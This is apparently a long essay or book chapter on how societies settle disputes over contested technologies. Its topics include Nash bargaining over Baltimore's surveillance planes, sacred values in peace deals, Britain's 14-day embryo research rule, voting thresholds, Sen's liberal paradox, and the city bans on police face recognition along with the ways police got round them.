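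Sometimes no single deal is better for both sides than no deal at all. Ord's remedies include taking turns, tossing a coin and adding a side payment. When several deals are better for both sides, the problem is choosing among them.

### What each side gets if the talks fail

In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict which deal two parties will choose. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. For every possible deal, the method calculates how much more each party would get than at the disagreement point, then multiplies the two gains together. It predicts that the parties will choose the deal with the largest product. If either party gains almost nothing, the product is small, so very lopsided deals tend not to be chosen.

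Nash derived this rule from four conditions. The parties shouldn't settle on one deal when another is better for both. Parties in identical positions should get the same. Taking away deals they wouldn't have chosen should make no difference. The units in which each party measures its satisfaction shouldn't matter either. Doubling all the liberties bloc's figures, for instance, doubles every product, so the same deal wins. Nash's method therefore avoids comparing how strongly different people feel, a comparison that can decide the result when a council adds up scores.

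Suppose the two blocs are considering three warrant rules, each of which would allow the planes and cover the street cameras and licence-plate readers too. The payoffs are invented:

| When the police need a warrant | Security gets | Liberties gets | Product if no deal means no planes | Product if the police can fly anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To follow anyone away from a crime scene | 6 | 3 | **18** | 3 |
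| Only to follow someone for more than a day | 9 | 1 | 9 | **4** |
| To look at any footage | 3 | 5 | 15 | Security refuses |

At first, neither bloc can act without the other. If the talks fail, the planes stay grounded, the other cameras stay unregulated, and both blocs get 0. The crime-scene rule then has the largest product, 18.

Now suppose that the police can launch the planes without asking anyone, as they did in 2016, and that this is worth 5 to the security bloc. It is worth less than 9 because a judge may throw out the evidence. The liberties bloc still gets 0, so the disagreement point is now (5, 0). The strictest rule is no longer an option because it gives the security bloc 3, less than the 5 it can get alone. The security bloc gains only 1 from the crime-scene rule and 4 from the one-day rule. Multiplying these by the liberties bloc's gains gives 3 for the crime-scene rule and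 4 for the one-day rule. The one-day rule therefore wins, and the liberties bloc gets 1 instead of 3.

The police never have to fly alone for this to happen. Nobody's opinion of the planes has changed either.

The blocs could also divide the year between two rules. If neither can act alone, the best division is nine months of the crime-scene rule and three of the strictest rule, which gives security 5.25 and liberties 3.5. If the police can fly anyway, the best division is five months of the crime-scene rule and seven of the one-day rule, which gives security 7.75 and liberties about 1.8. The result again shifts toward security, but by less than before.

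Power on the liberties bloc's side has the opposite effect. Suppose the police can't fly alone, but the liberties bloc expects to get 2 by going to court if the talks fail. The one-day rule would then leave the bloc worse off than suing, which rules it out. The product is 6 for the crime-scene rule and 9 for the strictest rule, so the strictest is chosen.

Nash's rule predicts what bargainers are likely to accept, which may be far from fair. Rawls objected that giving people shares according to their power to threaten is not a conception of justice. Bargaining also gives people a perverse incentive to start doing what others oppose. Ord worries that somebody might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop, and a police department that expects to negotiate over its planes has a similar reason to start flying them before the talks begin.

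A city can remove some of this advantage by changing what happens when there is no deal. Since 2018, the police in Oakland, California, have needed the city council's approval before acquiring new surveillance technology. If the two can't agree on terms, the police can't acquire the technology. Supporters of the technology can fairly say that this favours their opponents, but the council made the rule for surveillance technology in general, before most of the disputes it would affect.

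### Values that people will not sell

All of this assumes that a large enough gain on one thing can make up for a loss on another. Some people say that no gain can make up for a loss on the values they hold most firmly. A politician may suspect they are only holding out for a better offer.

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this by surveying 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They counted a value as sacred if a person refused to trade it for peace however great the benefit to their people. By this test, 46% of the settlers held the land sacred, 54% of the students held Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return sacred, and roughly 80% of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

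Everyone then read one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful concession. A third of the settlers, for example, read that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank in return for peace. Another third read the same deal with an American payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for a hundred years. The last third read that the Palestinians would also give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

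As an economist would expect, adding money to the deal made people who merely had a strong preference against the concession less angry and less inclined to support violence against the deal. But it made people who held the value sacred angrier, and more of them supported violence. Deals that offered a life free of war and terrorism had the same effect.

People who held the values sacred reacted more calmly to deals in which the other side made a sacrifice. The sacrifice cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half among these students, and the odds of strong support for a violent response by three quarters among these settlers. People didn't think the deals were more likely to succeed, so they weren't simply concluding that the other side was now serious about peace.

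These findings call for caution because the deals were imaginary, and people who refused them in a survey gave up no real money. Calling a value sacred can also be a good bargaining tactic because it discourages low offers. In August 2005 Israeli soldiers removed about 8,000 settlers from Gaza, with compensation, and met far less violence than many people had feared, although the settlers had no choice about leaving. Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with American students, had found that people would give up supposedly sacred commitments fairly easily, and some researchers called such values "pseudosacred". Ginges and colleagues replied that the scenarios in those experiments had been unrealistic.

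Much of the later support comes from overlapping research teams. According to The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran reported that material offers had also backfired over Iran's right to nuclear capability. A 2010 study by Morteza Dehghani, Atran and others found this effect in a small minority of Iranians, and only for nuclear energy, not nuclear weapons. If that is right, a foreign government that offered Iran money to give up enrichment would have insulted some of the people who cared most about peaceful use.

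*Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* scanned the brains of people who support Lashkar-et-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group. When participants made choices about sacred values, regions associated with deliberate control were less active, which fits the idea that participants weren't weighing the downsides. But *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* points out that such studies picked people for their extreme views, which limits how far the findings apply to the general public.

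Nobody seems to have run these experiments on Baltimore's residents. If some of them do hold privacy sacred, offering them jobs as analysts would backfire. An apology from the police for the secret flights of 2016 might help more, although it would not change the surveillance itself. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod discuss other ways to reach a compromise, including describing the value differently so that people can accept a deal without feeling that they have traded it away.

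### The committee that could count to 14

In 1978 Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England. IVF also let doctors keep an embryo in a dish and study it, and no British law covered such research. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a law.

The sixteen members of Britain's Warnock Committee could not have agreed on what an embryo is. Some saw it as a human life that nobody may destroy for science, and others as a cluster of cells with no interests of its own. In their 1984 report, they declined to say when a person begins and instead addressed how people should treat the embryo. They recommended that it have some legal protection, that researchers be required to hold a licence, and that nobody keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

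People could accept the 14-day limit for different reasons. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body's axis will run, appears at about that time. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so someone who thinks only individuals can have rights might feel there is no individual yet to protect. Someone worried about pain could note that the embryo has no nerve cells. Scientists gave up little, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. Officials got a rule they could enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock's explanation, that "everyone can count up to 14". She conceded that the number was partly arbitrary but denied that the committee had picked it at random.

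This was an incompletely theorised agreement, and some members did not join it. Three opposed all research that would destroy embryos. Four more objected to creating embryos specially for research, so the committee approved this by only nine to seven.

The committee's limit took another six years to become law. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped the research, but the bill ran out of time. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority, which applied the limit, while scientists campaigned to explain what they hoped to learn about infertility and inherited disease. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of that year made it a crime to keep an embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first. Within the limit, licensed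 researchers could use embryos left over from fertility treatment or make new ones, for purposes such as improving IVF and understanding miscarriage. They could not put an embryo used in research into a woman's womb.

For people who reject all such research, this was at best a modus vivendi. Kheriaty's *On Embryo-Destructive Research* makes their case in an American dispute over public funding. If the embryo is a living human being from the start, its age makes no difference. A time limit can even seem perverse from this point of view, since it requires researchers to end the embryo's life by a certain day.

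### When the limit began to matter

For 25 years, no one was able to break the rule. In early 2016, two teams published experiments in which human embryos survived for 12 or 13 days, and the teams ended the experiments partly because of the limit. Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes a collection of views on legal limit* explains that these were the first publications to raise the prospect of going past it.

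In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, relaxed its own 14-day limit on human embryo research, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021). The society set no new limit and instead asked for a special review of each proposal. The Health Council of the Netherlands later recommended a 28-day limit, as described in Bristows' *Human embryo research*. Britain's fertility regulator did the same in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Scientists know very little about the third and fourth weeks of development, when many miscarriages and birth defects may originate.

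Not all the reasons for limiting embryo research to 14 days support a 28-day limit. The regulator's reason still applies, because 28 days are as easy to count as 14. But by day 28 the embryo can no longer become twins, its heart has begun to beat and its nervous system has started to form. Someone who accepted the old limit because there was no individual yet, or no nerve cells, would need a new reason to accept the new one. People can agree on a rule more easily if they don't have to agree on the reasons for it, but they then have no shared reasons to rely on when circumstances change.

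The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, has been reviewing the rule since early 2025. In February, the council's *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) announced a citizens' summit, in which more than 100 people from across the country took part. The council planned to publish its conclusions in the autumn. In early December it was still offering the public several imagined futures for the rule on its website, without choosing among them, and the legal limit was still 14 days.

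The Netherlands changed a different rule, the one on where research embryos can come from. Until 2026 Dutch researchers could use only embryos left over from IVF, which were too old to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation. On 10 November the Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, after the lower house had approved the bill by 90 to 59. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the law keeps the 14-day limit and still forbids implanting the embryos or making genetic changes that children could inherit. Keeping those limits may have helped the bill pass, but it did little to satisfy opponents who objected to making a human life in order to destroy it.

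### Whether moving the line breaks the deal

Opponents of embryo research often warned that any limit would be relaxed once scientists wanted to exceed it. A move to 28 days would prove them partly right. They could also complain, in Ord's terms, of a failure of counterfactual trust. Until 2016 the scientists had promised not to do something they couldn't have done anyway, and many of them asked to change the promise soon after it began to restrict their research.

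The complaint has some force, but less than it would if the opponents had given their consent in exchange for the limit. They never did, and most of them voted against the law. Parliament did not promise to keep the limit permanently, and people who want treatments for miscarriage may reasonably ask it to reconsider. But the limit did give people confidence that researchers would stop where they had said they would. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025) credits the limit with building public trust through clarity and stability, and calls for care in changing it. An open vote on extending the limit to 28 days would put that trust at less risk than quietly reinterpreting the law's existing wording.

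Such a reinterpretation happened in the United States. Since 1996 Congress has attached the Dickey Amendment to a yearly spending law. This clause bars federal funding for creating embryos for research and for research that destroys them, but doesn't restrict privately funded work. Taxpayers who thought the research was killing didn't have to pay for it, and scientists could continue if they found another sponsor. After researchers in Wisconsin first derived stem cells from human embryos in 1998, the health department's chief lawyer decided that the clause covered only the act of destroying an embryo, so federal money could pay for later work on the cells. Kheriaty calls this reading "creative", and people who had relied on the clause understandably felt cheated. In 2001 President George W. Bush accepted the reading but limited funding to cell lines that already existed on 9 August of that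 year, so that nobody could get a grant by destroying another embryo.

### People who are not at the table

A deal can also satisfy both sides and harm somebody else. Ord acknowledges that moral trade guarantees an improvement only in the eyes of those who trade. He thinks the harm to others is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part, but that condition is demanding. In Baltimore, the security and liberties blocs could agree on a warrant rule that suits them both but ignores the business bloc and the commuters whom the cameras would also film. Residents who belong to no organised group have nobody to bargain for them, even though they may live under the flight path.

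A city can deal with some of this by publishing a draft and hearing objections before it signs. That is harder when the parties disagree about who the outsiders are. Opponents of embryo research believe every compromise since 1984 has left out the embryo, while supporters are concerned about the couples who will lose pregnancies that a few more days of research might have helped to explain. The committee could not have weighed the interests of both groups fairly without first deciding whether embryos have interests, a question its members had agreed to leave alone.

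## Dividing the decision among several authorities

People left out of a deal would be safer if it required their consent. But a city that needed everyone's consent would seldom decide anything. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out how to balance this protection against the difficulty of reaching a decision.

### How many must agree

Someone who joins a committee without knowing what it will have to decide risks harm from the other members' decisions, which Buchanan and Tullock call external costs. She will also spend time and effort reaching agreement, which they call decision-making costs. When more members have to agree, fewer decisions can go through against her wishes, but agreement takes longer. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the chapter that sets out the model, explains that bargaining gets much harder near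 unanimity. If a committee of nine needs only three votes and one member demands a lot for his, the others can ask somebody else. If it needs all nine, each member can hold out for most of the gain.

With invented figures for a committee of nine, the sums look like this:

| Votes needed | External costs | Decision costs | Total | Total if external costs halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 21 |
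| 3 | 24 | 3 | 27 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 7 | 21 | **14** |
| 7 | 6 | 14 | **20** | 17 |
| 9 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Requiring seven votes gives the lowest total. If the committee's decisions could do only half as much harm, requiring five would give the lowest total. If they could do three times as much harm, requiring unanimity would, with a total of 30 against 32 for seven votes.

Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group should use different rules for different decisions. They would ask for near-unanimity where a decision can take away a person's property or rights, and give the example of towns where an owner may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours to change the use of a plot. Sometimes even the best rule leaves members worse off than having no rule. If each member would lose 15 from unregulated use of a technology but 20 under a committee, the committee wouldn't be worth setting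 up. Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority, and write that 51% seems little better than 49%.

The table covers the harm a committee does by acting, but people can also suffer when it fails to act. Suppose five of the nine members want the police to fly surveillance planes, four don't, and a decision takes seven votes. If the police need permission, the planes stay on the ground, but if the planes are already flying and the committee has to vote to stop them, they keep flying. The British political philosopher Brian Barry gave the example of five strangers in a railway compartment with no sign about smoking. If they need unanimity to forbid smoking, one smoker gets his way against four objectors, and if they need unanimity to allow it, one objector gets her way against four smokers.

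In a committee of nine where everyone votes, five is the only threshold that gives the same result whether the question is to permit a use or to forbid it. Any higher threshold favours whatever happens without a decision, so its effect depends on which of the two questions the committee votes on. Buchanan and Tullock's cost curves don't show this advantage of simple majorities.

It makes sense to require the extra votes for whichever step is harder to undo. A committee that wrongly withholds the recipe for a virus can publish it next year, but it can't take back a recipe it has already published. Refusals also harm people, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment, so this isn't a reason to refuse everything. A committee can also set its permissions to expire unless they are renewed. The US Congress has done this with some surveillance powers, and three of them lapsed in March 2020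 because the House and the Senate could not agree on a renewal.

The model assumes that people choose the rule before they know which side they will be on, which is a serious limitation when aims compete. Buchanan and Tullock admit that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into fixed blocs, one of which is dominant when the rules are made. Members of Baltimore's liberties bloc know that they will still oppose the cameras next year. They would want a high threshold for permitting surveillance and a low one for stopping it, and the security bloc would want the reverse, so their dispute over the rule would repeat their dispute over the planes.

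### Letting each party decide its own part

A society can avoid some of these votes by giving each person or organisation sole control over certain matters. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, says you should decide things like the colour of your walls and the position you sleep in, even if a majority would like to decide them for you. He then proves that even very small private spheres can conflict with a wish that everybody shares.

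His example concerns one copy of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which British prosecutors had tried to suppress as obscene in 1960. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| **Lewd** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through a book than let Lewd enjoy it, but would most like nobody to read it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort more. If people may decide for themselves what they read, Prude will leave the book unread and Lewd will read it, even though both would prefer that Prude read it instead.

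By Sen's theorem, no rule can work for every combination of preferences, follow any preference that everyone shares, and give at least two people each the final say over one pair of options. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's doesn't need a condition about ignoring irrelevant options.

The same pattern could easily arise with dangerous research. Suppose two laboratories could each take the only sample of a new virus. The director of the safer laboratory would prefer that the sample be destroyed, but would rather study it herself than let the other laboratory have it. The director of the less safe laboratory would prefer that the safer one study it, since that would make the field look respectable, but would rather study it himself than have it destroyed. If each director decides only whether his or her own laboratory takes the sample, the less safe laboratory gets it, although both directors would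 have preferred that the safer one did.

One reply is that people can trade their rights. Prude can promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, argues that liberal principles lead naturally to rights that people can give up, so a liberal needn't reject an outcome everyone prefers. Sen objected that somebody would have to check that Prude was reading. Checking is easier for the laboratories, because an inspector can see who has the sample, but the directors would still face the usual problems of threats and trust in striking a bargain.

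Sen preferred to limit which preferences count, in a 1976 proposal that Suzumura (2007) reconstructs in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*. In this proposal, a liberal asks society to count only those of his preferences that fit with what other people want in their own spheres. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, and Prude would rather have nobody read it than read it. Together, these private choices rank Lewd reading above Prude reading, so if Lewd is a liberal, he withdraws his wish that Prude should read the book instead of him. One liberal is enough to remove the conflict, because that preference is then no longer shared.

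Asking people to set aside their objections to what others do privately works well for novels. It works less well for embryo research, because an opponent thinks an embryo's life is no more the scientist's private business than a child's would be. Before anyone can ask her to respect the scientist's private sphere, society has to decide what belongs in it, and she and the scientist disagree about that. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, describes a later result by the philosopher Hun Chung, who found that the conflict can persist even when people are allowed to describe the same events differently.

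Others have redefined rights. *Individual Rights Revisited*, by Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, argues that Sen's definition often clashes with ordinary ideas about rights, and proposes describing a right by the actions open to a person. Lewd then has a right to pick up the book, but not to decide how society ranks two outcomes. This is closer to how laws work, but both readers can still end up with a result that neither wanted. Saari and Petron (2019) would let a person decide only if the choice doesn't impose strong harm on others. Under that test, a university can refuse military research for itself, but a police department can't decide alone to film a whole city.

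British law on embryo research gives people control over some parts of the decision. The 1990 Act lets anyone with a conscientious objection refuse to take part, and scientists generally need the consent of the people whose egg and sperm made an embryo to use it. These rights protect a nurse who thinks the research is wrong and a couple who don't want their embryos studied. They don't stop the research, so they help people who want no part in it more than people who want it to end. Dennis Mueller's *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) suggests that if a constitution's drafters choose well which actions to protect, conflicts of Sen's kind will be rare and do little harm.

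### Many centres of decision

Authorities can also divide a decision by place and level. In 1961 the political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues defended the way American metropolitan areas were governed, by dozens of overlapping local governments that reformers wanted to merge. The three called such a system polycentric. It has several decision centres that are formally independent but adjust to one another by competing, signing contracts and taking disputes to court.

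Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, tested the idea of dividing authority by studying the police. In the early 1970s she and her students compared neighbourhoods patrolled by the large Indianapolis force with similar places nearby that had small forces. Residents served by the small forces generally reported better service. She later found that size mattered more for some tasks than for others. Small forces could run patrols well, but it made sense for several of them to share a crime laboratory.

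Supporters claim three main advantages for polycentric governance. The most obvious is that each place can have rules that fit what its residents want. Suppose two towns have 100 people each, and 80 people in the first want police cameras but only 30 in the second do. A single vote across both towns would allow the cameras by 110 to 90, leaving 90 people unhappy. If each town decides for itself, only 50 are unhappy. US states likewise made different choices about embryo research. After President Bush limited federal funding in 2001, California's voters approved $3 billion of state money for stem cell research in 2004, while South Dakota kept a law against research that destroys embryos.

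Local governments can also learn from one another's experiments. In 2021 New York City began to require shops that collect customers' biometric data, such as measurements of their faces, to put up a sign. Next City's *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* describes how Lawrence Dupre, a legislator in Erie County, around Buffalo, first proposed copying the New York law, then decided that a sign would in effect give shops permission to collect the data. The county instead banned most such collection by private businesses, with fines of up to $5,000 a day.

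The third advantage is that people who dislike one town's rule can move to another. This helps a researcher with job offers in two states more than a family with a mortgage. The risk of losing residents also gives town officials some reason to listen to them.

The case for dividing the decision depends on its effects staying roughly where it was made. A virus that escapes from a laboratory in a permissive country can spread to a strict one. Even when nothing escapes, customers can go to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules, and if it will serve everyone, the other jurisdictions' rules hardly matter. When Elinor Ostrom recommended polycentric efforts against climate change in 2010, she also warned that polluting activity might move to places with looser rules. Some people also object to a practice wherever it happens. South Dakotans who think destroying an embryo is killing, for example,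 have little reason to mind less when it happens in California.

### The city bans on face recognition

Police use face recognition software to compare a photograph, say from a shop's camera, with a database of faces and get a list of likely matches. In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to stop the police and other city departments from using the software. Mehrotra (2019) reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* that it was the first American city to do so.

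The ordinance also barred departments from keeping information produced by facial recognition software, and required them to get the board's approval before acquiring other new surveillance technology. According to VentureBeat's *San Francisco supervisors vote to ban facial recognition software* (2019), Aaron Peskin, who wrote the ordinance, cited a test in which Amazon's software had mistaken 28 members of Congress for criminals, as well as China's use of the technology to track Uighurs. Better software would make fewer such mistakes, but it would also make that kind of tracking more effective. Catherine Stefani, the supervisor who voted no, said that her questions about public safety remained unanswered.

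The ban covered only what was under the city's authority. The Las Vegas Review-Journal noted that it did not affect federal agencies at airports and ports, or personal and business use. Berkeley and Oakland soon adopted similar bans, Austin followed in 2020, and Portland, Oregon, went further that year by also restricting private businesses. Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum* reports that Anchorage's assembly voted 10–1 in 2023 for a ban with an exception for investigations involving several agencies. California's three-year partial moratorium on police use had ended that January.

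Police in cities that banned facial recognition could still ask neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported, citing police documents, that San Francisco's force had asked other agencies for at least five searches since the ban, none of which appeared to help. Austin's police had received the results of at least 13, apparently with some matches, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Police Found Ways to Use Facial Recognition Tech After Their Cities Banned It*. *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help* (Kennedy, 2024) recounts a less direct method described by San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin. Officers sent other departments "be on the lookout" flyers with a suspect's photograph, which any recipient could run through the software without being asked.

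A non-profit group, Secure Justice, sued San Francisco's police that July. The force had by then admitted getting round the ban six times and blamed most of the cases on two officers, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. Six searches in about five years is a small number for a large police force, so the ban probably prevented most of the use it was meant to prevent. But the count covers only recorded searches, and sending out a flyer creates no record of what its recipients do with it. Unrecorded searches would also make it impossible to learn how many crimes go unsolved because of a ban, since the police would still be getting some of the technology's benefit.

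Information can also leak in the other direction. In May 2026 a routine audit by San Francisco's police found that a regional intelligence centre in California had searched their licence-plate database 299 times for federal or out-of-state agencies over about a year (Zhou, 2026, *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries*). The access rules had not prevented these searches, and the police then cut off the centre's access.

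In April 2025, Milwaukee's police disclosed that they had no face recognition system of their own and used other agencies' searches instead. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) describes a February 2026 hearing at which a member of the city's Fire and Police Commission said she had only just learned that the department was "borrowing" the technology. A day later the department announced that it would stop all use, including through other agencies. The police union replied that removing the tool risked shifting danger onto residents. Because the ban is the chief's directive, a later chief could presumably withdraw it.

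San Francisco's ban has grown weaker since 2019. In March 2024 the city's voters passed Proposition E, which gave the police more freedom to use surveillance technology. According to Kennedy, it let them use face-scanning cameras and drones without the board's prior approval. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026), a critical article from a local news site, argues that the ban has become ineffective and that private businesses are also watching people more. Supporters can answer that the voters overruled eight supervisors, and that this is how local democracy should work.

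Other cities permit face recognition under conditions. The council of Lawton, Oklahoma, adopted rules before its police had bought any software. Every search would need a case number and leave a permanent record, about 26 staff would have access, and officers could not arrest anyone because of a match alone. Biometric Update's *Police policy on facial recognition use earns OK in Lawton* also reports that Oklahoma City had already approved a purchase from Clearview AI, which searches a huge collection of faces from the internet. So residents of different cities get different policies, much as the Ostroms would have hoped. But officers from a city with strict rules can also use the software of a more permissive city.

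In October 2026 the council of Tempe, Arizona, voted 6–1 to ban cameras that read licence plates, according to FOX 10's *Tempe becomes first Arizona city to ban automated license plate reader cameras* (2026). Bloomington, Indiana, voted unanimously for a ban the same week. WFIU News' *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026) quotes a sponsor of the ordinance who wanted to protect residents from federal immigration agents. She acknowledged that the state police and the university's police could still use their own readers in the city. The ordinance also bans city surveillance cameras whose footage could go to a third party, so the city will not have that footage for others to request.

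A city has even less power over the federal government. In May 2026 Portland's council voted 8–4 to ban law enforcement officers from wearing masks, but the ordinance's main sponsor said it "cannot and will not unmask ICE agents" (federal immigration officers). A federal appeals court had just halted a similar California rule because states probably can't regulate federal officers like this. Willamette Week's *City Council Passes Law Enforcement Mask Ban* (2026) reports that one councillor who voted against the ordinance feared it would raise false hopes. Face recognition poses a similar problem for residents who mainly fear federal surveillance, because their city can refuse to help federal agents but can't control what technology they use.

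### One regulator, vetoes or many centres

Giving one regulator the whole decision avoids a lot of argument. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's book, grants that dictatorship would be the best arrangement if only the effort of deciding mattered. Vetoes protect everyone who has one but make decisions much slower. Letting many authorities each set their own rules allows people who disagree to live under different ones. Which arrangement works best depends on how far a technology's effects spread and whether anyone can undo them.

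| | Suits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single regulator** | Frequent decisions with effects over a wide area | Licensing power reactors | A mistake applies everywhere |
| **Mutual vetoes** | Rare steps that nobody can undo | Launching a nuclear missile | One person can block a useful step |
| **Many centres** | Local, reversible uses that people value differently | Cameras in city parks | The most permissive centre may serve everyone |

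Nuclear power needs frequent technical decisions, and an accident can contaminate land across a border, so towns can't sensibly set their own safety standards. A national regulator can hire enough engineers to judge a reactor design. But it can't tell a country whether to want nuclear power, and if it tries, opponents will stop trusting its safety judgments.

American crews who control land-based nuclear missiles work under a two-person rule, so no officer can launch one alone. Giving each officer a veto does little harm, because both train for the same procedure and a wrong launch would be far worse than a delayed one. Vetoes would be a poor way to approve vaccines, because people may die during each month of delay and opponents could block even a safe product. Someone must also decide who gets a veto, which is easy for a missile crew but very hard when the decision is whether one country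 may cool the planet.

Dividing a decision among several authorities suits a dispute about values better than either alternative, provided that people object to living with a use themselves and not to its happening anywhere. For example, universities can adopt different policies on military research. Division fails for software that anyone can copy, because one permissive country is enough to make it available to everyone. It also fails to restrain a customer who needs only one willing supplier, such as the Department of War after Anthropic refused its terms.

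Different parts of a technology can need different arrangements. For face recognition, each city could decide whether its police may use the software, while a state law barred any police force from running searches for officers whose city had banned the software. The state could require police forces to respect one another's rules and keep records that an auditor could check, without taking a side on face recognition. The state law would not cover federal agencies, which only Congress or the president could bind.
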